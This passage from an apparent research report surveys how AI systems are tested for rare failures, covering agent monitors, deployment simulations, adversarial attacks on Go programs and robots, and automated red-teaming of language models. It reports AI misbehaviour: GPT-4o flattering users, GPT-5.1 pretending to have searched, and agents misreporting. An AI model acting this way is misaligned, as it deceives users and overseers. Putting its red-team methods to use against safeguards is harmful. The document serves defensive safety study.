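Random rollouts limit how much any one region can add to the expected failure rate. After n rollouts and perfect fixes, a region with probability q adds q(1 − q)ⁿ. This is largest when q is about 1/n and never exceeds about 0.37/n. After 100,000 rollouts, no single region should cause more than about four failures per million uses on average. Red-teaming has no such limit, since it can miss a common region indefinitely.

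Many rare failure regions can still add up. A program with 1,000 such regions, each causing a failure once in a million uses, fails about once in 1,000 uses. With 100,000 rollouts, a tester would find about 95 of the regions, and fixing those would lower the failure rate only from 0.001 to about 0.0009.

### Inputs that pass once and fail later

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often a language model answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants, and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The table gives estimates for four of the models.

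| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would answer correctly on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it gets the same few questions wrong nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna's errors vary far more from one try to the next. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

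Running each input once gives the right overall failure rate on average, but it misses some of the inputs that can fail. If the model fails a question one time in six, a single run misses the failure 83% of the time, and the developer then has no reason to train on that question.

Failure regions can also be irregular. Failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures. A tester who checks a fix with a few similar questions could easily miss the one that still fails.

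These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

### Why training on rollouts misses rare behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common version changes the weights in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | x), with Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the other responses).

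Here x is the prompt, oᵢ is one of the sampled responses and rᵢ is its reward. The term ∇ log π(oᵢ | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The sum includes only sampled responses, so training does not directly correct a harmful response that the model never produced.

Suppose the assistant obeys a certain injection once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples eight responses at a time. In 99.2% of these groups, all eight responses resist the injection and get the same reward, so every Aᵢ is zero and the weights don't change. If the injection never appears in the training emails, training has no chance to correct the failure.

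Training can still affect the rare response indirectly. Updates for other prompts change the same weights, and making good responses more likely leaves less probability for other responses. But these side effects aren't aimed at reducing the failure and could even make it more common.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor an AI agent. The monitor checks each action the agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight of the monitor's decisions at each of 4,111 points in the training runs. All eight were right at 54.8% of the points and all eight were wrong at 5.0%. Reinforcement learning therefore had no direct signal at about 60% of the points, because it had no mix of right and wrong decisions to compare. These included the points where the monitor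 most needed correction.

After training, 15.1% of the monitor's decisions at the always-wrong points were correct. Some of this improvement probably isn't due to training, since a model that is wrong eight times in a row may still be right occasionally. Adding a teacher, a copy of the monitor that could see the correct answer and gave feedback on every word, raised the figure only to 16.9%.

### Adding violations that agents rarely commit

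A developer can also write examples of the missing behaviour. Gu and colleagues began with two existing collections of agents' runs, in which some kinds of violation were rare or absent. They had GPT-5.6 write 512 more unsafe runs, 328 targeting the monitor's own errors and 184 targeting kinds of violation with too few examples. Each unsafe run had a safe counterpart that was identical up to the decisive action, so the monitor couldn't learn to flag the whole situation.

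In the new runs, the share of violations in which an agent misreported or left out something important grew 7.9-fold. The share involving mistakes about the current state of a task grew 3.6-fold, and the share involving mishandled incidents grew 3.2-fold. More violations started with an agent's stored memory or with another agent, and fewer with the user's request. The red-team model's runs still barely covered environmental damage and faulty governing policies.

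Training on these runs improved every reported measure. The monitor let fewer violations through and interrupted fewer safe runs. None of the test runs came from the red-team model, so the benefit extended to violations from other sources. Even so, the smaller version of the finished monitor let 27.6% of unsafe runs through.

The comparison doesn't show whether the monitor improved because the extra runs were different or because there were more of them. It also doesn't show whether an agent trained on the same runs would commit fewer violations, because the researchers trained only the monitor.

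### Searching for rare failures in simulated agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) showed how long random testing can take to find rare failures. The paper tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid robot standing. The typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 random runs. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 runs, more than in the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

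Their faster method used records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. They trained a network on these records to predict which starting positions were dangerous. They then drew many positions from the ordinary distribution and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

| Agent | Random runs to find a failure (median) | Runs with the predictor (median) | Typical saving |
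|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

Another method replayed the starting positions from which the agent had failed during training. It often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents, so a developer who only reran old failures would have thought that agent safe. The agent had learned to cope with those positions but still fell from others.

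Testers can use a directed search to estimate reliability, as they can with random rollouts, if they correct for the search's bias. If the search picks a position ten times as often as ordinary use does, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing, to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

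The method depends on the finished agent failing in much the same way as its earlier versions. If training creates a new weakness, the predictor may assign a low risk to the positions that expose it, and the search will then rarely try them.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

A developer can sometimes estimate from a small sample how often a failure will occur, even if the failure doesn't appear in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a model that refuses a harmful request still has some probability of answering it. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, so they didn't need the model to generate that answer.

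The researchers found that the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query rises predictably with the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹. That query has a one-in-ten chance of getting a harmful answer, although none of the first 100 had more than a one-in-100-million chance. In general, −log p for the worst of n queries falls as a power of n. They fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in each sample.

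They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In a smaller experiment that sampled full responses, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

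These forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. In the experiments on dangerous substances, one model wrote all the queries for a given substance from a single prompt, without adapting them to the target's answers. The method can therefore show how a known kind of request becomes risky at scale, but not what happens when someone invents a new kind. Jones and colleagues point out that optimised attacks have different weaknesses. They can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and they can miss real ones by attacking the wrong part of the system.

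### Failures that real conversations reveal

Staged tests can miss failures that are fairly common in real use. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI wrote about "production evaluations", tests based on real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later tried this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut off each conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade that reply.

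The researchers studied a failure called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour before the release. The researchers found it with an automated audit when they later simulated the release using older conversations.

They also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Thirteen kinds of prohibited content changed in real frequency by at least 1.5-fold between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for seven. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The difficult prompts produced no extremist content from either model, while the simulation predicted a rise, though only to 1.3. Models also recognise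 staged tests more easily, which may change how they behave.

The simulation was less accurate at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked.

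Even a sample of hundreds of thousands of replies can miss rare failures. The researchers searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the 3/n rule, that would rule out rates above about 0.4 per 100,000. They claimed only to rule out rates above about 2.9 per 100,000, mainly because they assumed their audit might overlook a behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times. They also noted that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

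Users' reactions can help identify failures that nobody defined beforehand. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose misbehaviour from these reactions. This works only if users notice that something is wrong, and sometimes they like the misbehaviour.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks.

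The offline tests, which ran the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small share of real users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said that it "felt" slightly off. They weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable offline and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

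The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

The A/B test sampled real use, so it very probably included many sycophantic replies. The problem was the oracle, because the company judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. People often approve of replies that flatter them, so a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely.

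The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training therefore rewarded some of the same reactions that the A/B test counted as success, so the test was poorly suited to catching the failure. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

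## When an agent is trained against an adversary, do other exploits remain?

A game-playing agent can practise against an opponent that exploits its mistakes, rather than waiting for rare situations to turn up by chance. The easiest such opponent to provide is a copy of itself. In self-play, the current version of an agent plays against itself or its older versions, and training makes the winning moves more likely. If one copy happens to find a winning trick, the other has to learn a defence, so self-play tends to remove exploits that are easy to discover.

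Self-play tests only the strategies that the agent's copies come to play. A strange strategy might beat the agent every time, but a copy has to try it before training can reward it, and its opening moves may look like blunders to an agent that has learned to play well. Self-play will almost never find such a strategy, however many games the copies play. In theory, self-play can reach an equilibrium in which nobody can exploit either side, but only if each side keeps learning the best reply to the other. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, note that deep reinforcement learning may never find that reply.

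An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular agent, called the victim, whose weights stay fixed. The victim's exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain from its mistakes:

exploitability(π) = max u(α, π) − v,

where u(α, π) is the average score of opponent α against victim π, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the score an opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Perfect play gives 0, so the exploitability is 0.25. An adversary that alternates between rock and paper gains only 0.125. Training an adversary therefore shows that the victim is at least so exploitable, but a weak adversary doesn't show that the victim is safe.

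### Robots that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. An adversary trained for 20 million steps stopped the runner in 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

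To find out why the adversary won, the researchers hid its position from the runner, which then won 99% of games. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner lose more often. The adversary evidently won because what the runner saw confused it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

The researchers then trained the runner against this adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. The runner also lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Mixing in games against the normal blocker mostly prevented this, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about nine percentage points more than before.

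A new adversary trained against the repaired runner won at least as often as the first one had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it. It also beat the original runner, so the repair probably hadn't created this weakness. The first search had found a different way to win. Gleave and colleagues think the repair did protect the runner from being confused, because the second adversary had to resort to physical contact. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one game.

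### Training against many opponents

A single adversary may find only one way to win, so a developer could train the agent against many adversaries. Czempin and Gleave tried this with populations of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting agent, which is a harder test than replaying the opponents it had trained against.

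In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents. Training that agent took 81 times as much computing, because each opponent trained for as long as the agent did. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat this agent on average, but those trained against self-play agents became less effective after about 20 million steps. The advantage of training with many opponents therefore depends on how long the adversary trains.

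In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Adversaries did much better than ordinary opponents against a watcher trained by self-play, but only after the researchers let the players exchange meaningless messages. Training the watcher against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and using four, eight or sixteen worked no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, while Laser Tag has many variations.

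They also describe a 2020 experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues, in which the adversaries disturbed the physics of a single agent's world. Training against a population of adversaries made the agent more robust than training against one, including to adversaries from other training runs, but the benefit levelled off at a fairly small population. Disturbing the physics may allow fewer distinct attacks than playing a game does.

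Adding opponents is an inefficient way to get variety if many of them learn the same thing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an adversary. Cooperative games pose another problem, because an adversary can lower the victim's score by refusing to cooperate. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a plain adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins. The victims had done nothing wrong, so the score was a poor measure of their weaknesses. Adversaries designed to avoid such sabotage found real weaknesses, and training against them made agents more robust.

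### The ring that KataGo couldn't see

The simulated robots weren't especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is called its number of visits.

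In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The researchers trained an adversary in games against a frozen KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies but couldn't see the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

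Repeating the attack against the patched KataGo produced a completely different exploit. The new "cyclic" adversary builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. Most amateurs can beat this adversary, yet it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. It also worked without the patch's passing rule, so the patch hadn't caused the weakness.

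A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs it had not trained against.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on these attacks. Rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn how to handle them. Wu had earlier suggested, in *Go has been un-solved*, that the network judges groups by a simple way of counting their neighbouring empty points. This shortcut would work in over 99.9% of cases, so self-play would almost never penalise it.

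### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on positions with rings. A small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-picked examples. The original adversary's win rate dropped to zero. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues won 65% against the December 2023 network, both at 4,096 visits.

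They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

Wu added positions from the ring and gift attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero. Another adversary then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by building a larger, oblong ring.

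The second defence was an arms race between KataGo and its adversaries, similar to the one OpenAI later ran between language models with GPT-Red. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it usually kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two more adversaries, trained only against the final network, beat it at 512 visits but won at most 5% of games at 4,096.

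The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. The researchers trained the new network from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players. The original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after further training the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design was not the main cause of the vulnerability.

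| Network attacked | What the attack looked like | New training (GPU-days) | Win rate | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring around a small group | 2,223 | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Ring, built slightly differently | 1,155 | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Ring with nearly the same interior every time | 1,098 | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 1,697 | 91% | 512 |
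| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 293 | 75% | 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a small diamond | 1,005 | 59% | 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Long ring with loosely joined stones | 1,237 | 81% | 512 |
| After nine rounds | Square ring, after passing for several moves | 211 | 91% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 409 | 78% | 65,536 |

Other designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs lost significantly less often to the ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo has since released a transformer network, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it gives stronger analysis and misreads complicated fights less often. Those improvements are little evidence that it resists ring attacks, since Tseng and colleagues'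 transformer also played well and still lost to them. Testing that would require training a new adversary against the new network.

### Narrow search or poor generalisation?

Exploits can remain after adversarial training because the adversary never found them, or because the victim learned too little from the ones the adversary did find. The runner's second weakness seems to be one the search missed, since confusing someone and tripping them are different tricks. The same seems true of KataGo, where the early pass and the gift are also different tricks.

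Tseng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained 15 adversaries against networks that had already practised on rings, and 14 of the adversaries still used a ring. The size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it varied, but to a human these are all the same attack, and anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others. The main problem for rings was generalisation, since KataGo had seen plenty of examples and still hadn't learned the general idea.

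The count of 14 is weaker evidence of how common other kinds of exploit are, because thirteen of those adversaries started from one that could already build rings and so were likely to build more. Only two others started from an early version that couldn't, and one of these found a ring while the other found the gift. More fresh starts might have turned up other weaknesses.

Wu's account combines both explanations. Rings can differ in size, the number of empty points around them, whether the group inside can survive, and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Each adversary converges on one or two that work, and its training does little to push it toward others. A network that learned as humans do would need only a few examples, but KataGo may need examples of a great many combinations.

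Training did protect against some unfamiliar rings. The network from the nine-round arms race lost 5% of games to the adversary trained against the December 2023 network. The last adversary from the arms race beat the December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits, while the adversary that built long, loose rings won 4%. This is close to a cross-method test, because the December 2023 network had practised on hand-picked positions and the arms-race network had practised against trained adversaries. The arms race may have given broader protection, but it also used a much larger share of adversarial games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

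Win rates also make generalisation look worse than it is. If training taught the network to handle 99% of possible rings, an adversary could still win every game by building one of the remaining 1%. Its win rate would show that a weakness remains, but not how large it is. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training did shrink the weakness, because the adversary they trained against the December 2023 network had to build almost the same shape every time.

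### Does each round make attacks more expensive?

A defender might accept that some exploits will always remain, as long as finding them takes too much computing. *Beyond the Board* says that new attacks on the defended networks took more computing than attacks on the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought much more adversarial training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

The reported compute figures give this argument mixed support. Against successive KataGo networks, the new training needed for a ring attack fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 1,098 and then to 293, but each adversary built on an earlier one. Starting from scratch, an attacker would have needed 2,223 GPU-days for the original attack and 3,378, 4,476 and 3,671 for the next three. The last attack needed about 65% more than the original, but KataGo's own training had roughly doubled in the meantime. As a share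 of the victim's training, the four totals were 10%, 13%, 13% and 9%.

The arms race more clearly increased the compute needed for an attack, at least for attacks that work when KataGo searches deeply. Training the final adversary and all its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times as much as the original adversary. The adversary with the long, loose ring was trained almost from scratch and took only about 500 GPU-days to win over 60% of games at 256 visits. But at 4,096 visits, its win rate had stalled at 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, while the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network.

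These figures are upper limits on the compute an attacker needs, because a better method or a luckier run might need less. Luck seems to matter a great deal. Tseng and colleagues think the 1,098-day attack was slow because of a long training schedule and an awkward choice of ring, rather than because the December 2023 network was harder to beat than its successor.

Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. The researchers suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, but this would require a way to find attacks with much less compute.

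An attack also takes less effort once somebody has published it. The team's Go expert studied the records of the oblong-ring attack and tried it by hand against the December 2023 network. It worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

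## Does training on attacks from red-team models stop attacks found in other ways?

Training rewards a red-team language model when its prompts get a harmful answer from the target model. The red-team model usually finds an attack that works and then produces variations of it, much as most of KataGo's adversaries settled on one or two shapes of ring. A developer who trains the target on those prompts may remove one failure region thoroughly and leave the others in place.

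### The red-team objective

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set out the usual training objective. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. Training maximises

(average harm score) − β × KL(attacker ‖ reference).

The KL term measures how far the attacker's writing has drifted from that of an ordinary language model, called the reference, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without a penalty like this, the attacker tends to produce gibberish, because classifiers give meaningless text misleading scores. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trained two attackers on the harm score alone, and neither found a working attack.

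An attacker that optimised this objective perfectly would write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p_ref(x) × exp(harm(x)/β),

where p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability of writing x. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally natural and have harm scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With β at 0.1, the attacker should write the first kind about 20 times as often as the second. With β at 0.05, it should do so about 400 times as often. The objective therefore favours a few high-scoring prompts even when others work reasonably well.

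In practice, training narrows the search further because the attacker learns only from prompts it has tried. Once one kind of prompt earns high rewards, the attacker generates more of that kind and has fewer chances to discover other kinds. Researchers call this mode collapse. In one of Yun and colleagues' examples, an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly generated almost the same question about getting into a secure network.

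The problem doesn't always show up in success rates. Kwon and colleagues had each of several attackers write 1,024 prompts against a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the groups.

| Attacker | Share of prompts that succeeded | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
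| Jailbreak-R1, a larger model that reasons before it writes | 7.4% | 75 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

A developer who looked only at success rates would rank PPO far above Jailbreak-R1, which found 25 times as many distinct attacks.

### Ways to widen the search

A novelty reward gives the attacker a higher score for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. It helped PPO only a little in this comparison. In Yun and colleagues' examples, the prompts from the attacker with a novelty reward varied in wording but were still about weaknesses in computer networks.

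A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, learns to write prompts in proportion to their reward instead of chasing the highest reward. If the harm scores of 0.9 and 0.6 were the rewards, it would write the two kinds of prompt 60% and 40% of the time. Training minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing prompt x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the attacker has to learn an estimate of Z. Kwon and colleagues blame errors in this estimate for unstable training and mode collapse. Their own method compares prompts in pairs, which makes Z cancel out:

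[log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

It also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise.

The number of attacks found depended heavily on the penalty for unnatural text. When Kwon and colleagues multiplied the reward by the reference model's probability, the pairwise method found 20 distinct attacks. When they replaced this penalty with a filter that rejects a prompt only if its seven least likely tokens (words or parts of words) are too improbable on average, the same method found 108. The original penalty kept the attacks readable, but it also kept them close to what the reference model would have written.

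Other methods specify in advance how the attacks should vary. Rainbow Teaming keeps a grid of prompts, with attack styles along one side and topics along the other, and searches for a good prompt for each cell. This spreads the search, but only across the styles and topics its designers listed.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than eight trillion ways, so a small neural network learns which combinations are likely to work. Over 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, the most aggressive version succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random combinations. People had already documented all the requests and tactics, although the combinations may be new.

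### Retraining the target during the search

Active Attacks changes the target instead. It works as follows:

1. Train an attacker against the current target, and save every prompt with a high enough harm score.
2. Train the target to refuse the saved prompts, so that they stop earning rewards.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its store of recent prompts.
4. Repeat, for five rounds by default.

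The first attacker finds the easiest attacks, and each later one has to find different ones. At the end, an attacker trains on the prompts from every round so that it generates a mix of them. The search took about 22.5 hours, and retraining the target added only 78 minutes.

Yun and colleagues then ran a cross-method test on four small models from different families. For each search method, they collected 1,024 prompts, trained the target model to refuse them, and attacked the trained model with prompts from every method. The table shows the defence rate, the percentage of attack prompts that failed to produce a harmful reply, averaged over the four targets and three runs of each.

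| Target trained on attacks from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO + novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search method | 7.9 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| REINFORCE | 100.0 | 83.0 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| PPO + novelty | 86.6 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| GFlowNet | 93.4 | 83.6 | 97.9 | 71.9 |
| Active Attacks | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

Each of the four targets resisted nearly all the attacks from the method it had trained on, but three of them let through between 28% and 55% of the prompts from Active Attacks. A developer who tested each target only with the method it had trained on would have thought all four defences were almost perfect.

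Training on prompts from Active Attacks protected against GFlowNet's prompts much better than the reverse. On the smallest target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time after training on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time after training on Active Attacks prompts. Across all four targets, the figures were about 28% and 0.24%. Yun and colleagues describe the first pair as a 440-fold difference, but the exact ratio is unreliable because 0.07% is only about two prompts across the three runs.

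The most likely explanation is that Active Attacks includes much of what an ordinary GFlowNet search does. Its first round is a GFlowNet search against the original target, so it probably collects many of the easy attacks that the ordinary search would find. The later rounds add attacks that the ordinary search seldom reaches. All the reinforcement-learning methods had the same number of queries to the classifier, so the wider coverage did not come from making more queries.

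Training on the narrower set still helped against attacks from outside it. Training on GFlowNet's prompts reduced the success rate of Active Attacks from about 89% to 28%, about a third of its original level. Some of the Active Attacks prompts probably resembled ones GFlowNet had found, so this ratio mixes the r and s of the earlier model and doesn't measure spillover alone.

Results also differ widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On Gemma 3 4B, the reported mean and spread imply that the PPO attacker's prompts succeeded against the untrained target almost every time in two runs and almost never in the third. After training on GFlowNet's prompts, the target resisted all of PPO's prompts in two runs and none in the other. When an attacker has collapsed onto one kind of prompt, the target resists all of its prompts or none, depending on whether the other method's training data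 covers that kind.

The narrowness seems to come from the prompts rather than from the model trained on them. Yun and colleagues trained much larger models on the prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter target. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.3% of a mixed set of attacks after training on prompts from Active Attacks, and 70.5% after training on prompts from GFlowNet.

### One classifier for everything

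A single classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied the attackers' reward signal, classified attacks as successful or not, and sorted them into categories. If it could not recognise some kind of harm, searches could not find that harm and tests could not show that it remained, as with region 3 of the email assistant. The prompts from Active Attacks covered six of the classifier's 11 hazard categories.

The classifier also counted some harmless exchanges as failures. One of the successful "attacks" was a question about how doctors treat tetanus. Learning to refuse such questions raises the target's defence rate but makes it less useful. Yun and colleagues found little change on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether a model refuses ordinary medical questions.

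They also repeated the attack search with another classifier, HarmAug-Guard. Active Attacks found more varied prompts than GFlowNet, and 87% of its prompts succeeded, compared with 82% of GFlowNet's. This makes it less likely that the variety of its prompts depends on a quirk of Llama Guard 2. They did not redo the cross-method table with this classifier.

Other oracles make different errors. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compares model judges with detectors that match fixed text patterns. A judge can check for anything a tester can describe, but its verdicts may be inconsistent. A detector is accurate on the patterns it covers, but it can miss an attack that succeeds in an unexpected way or count an unusually worded refusal as a success.

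### A second cross-method test

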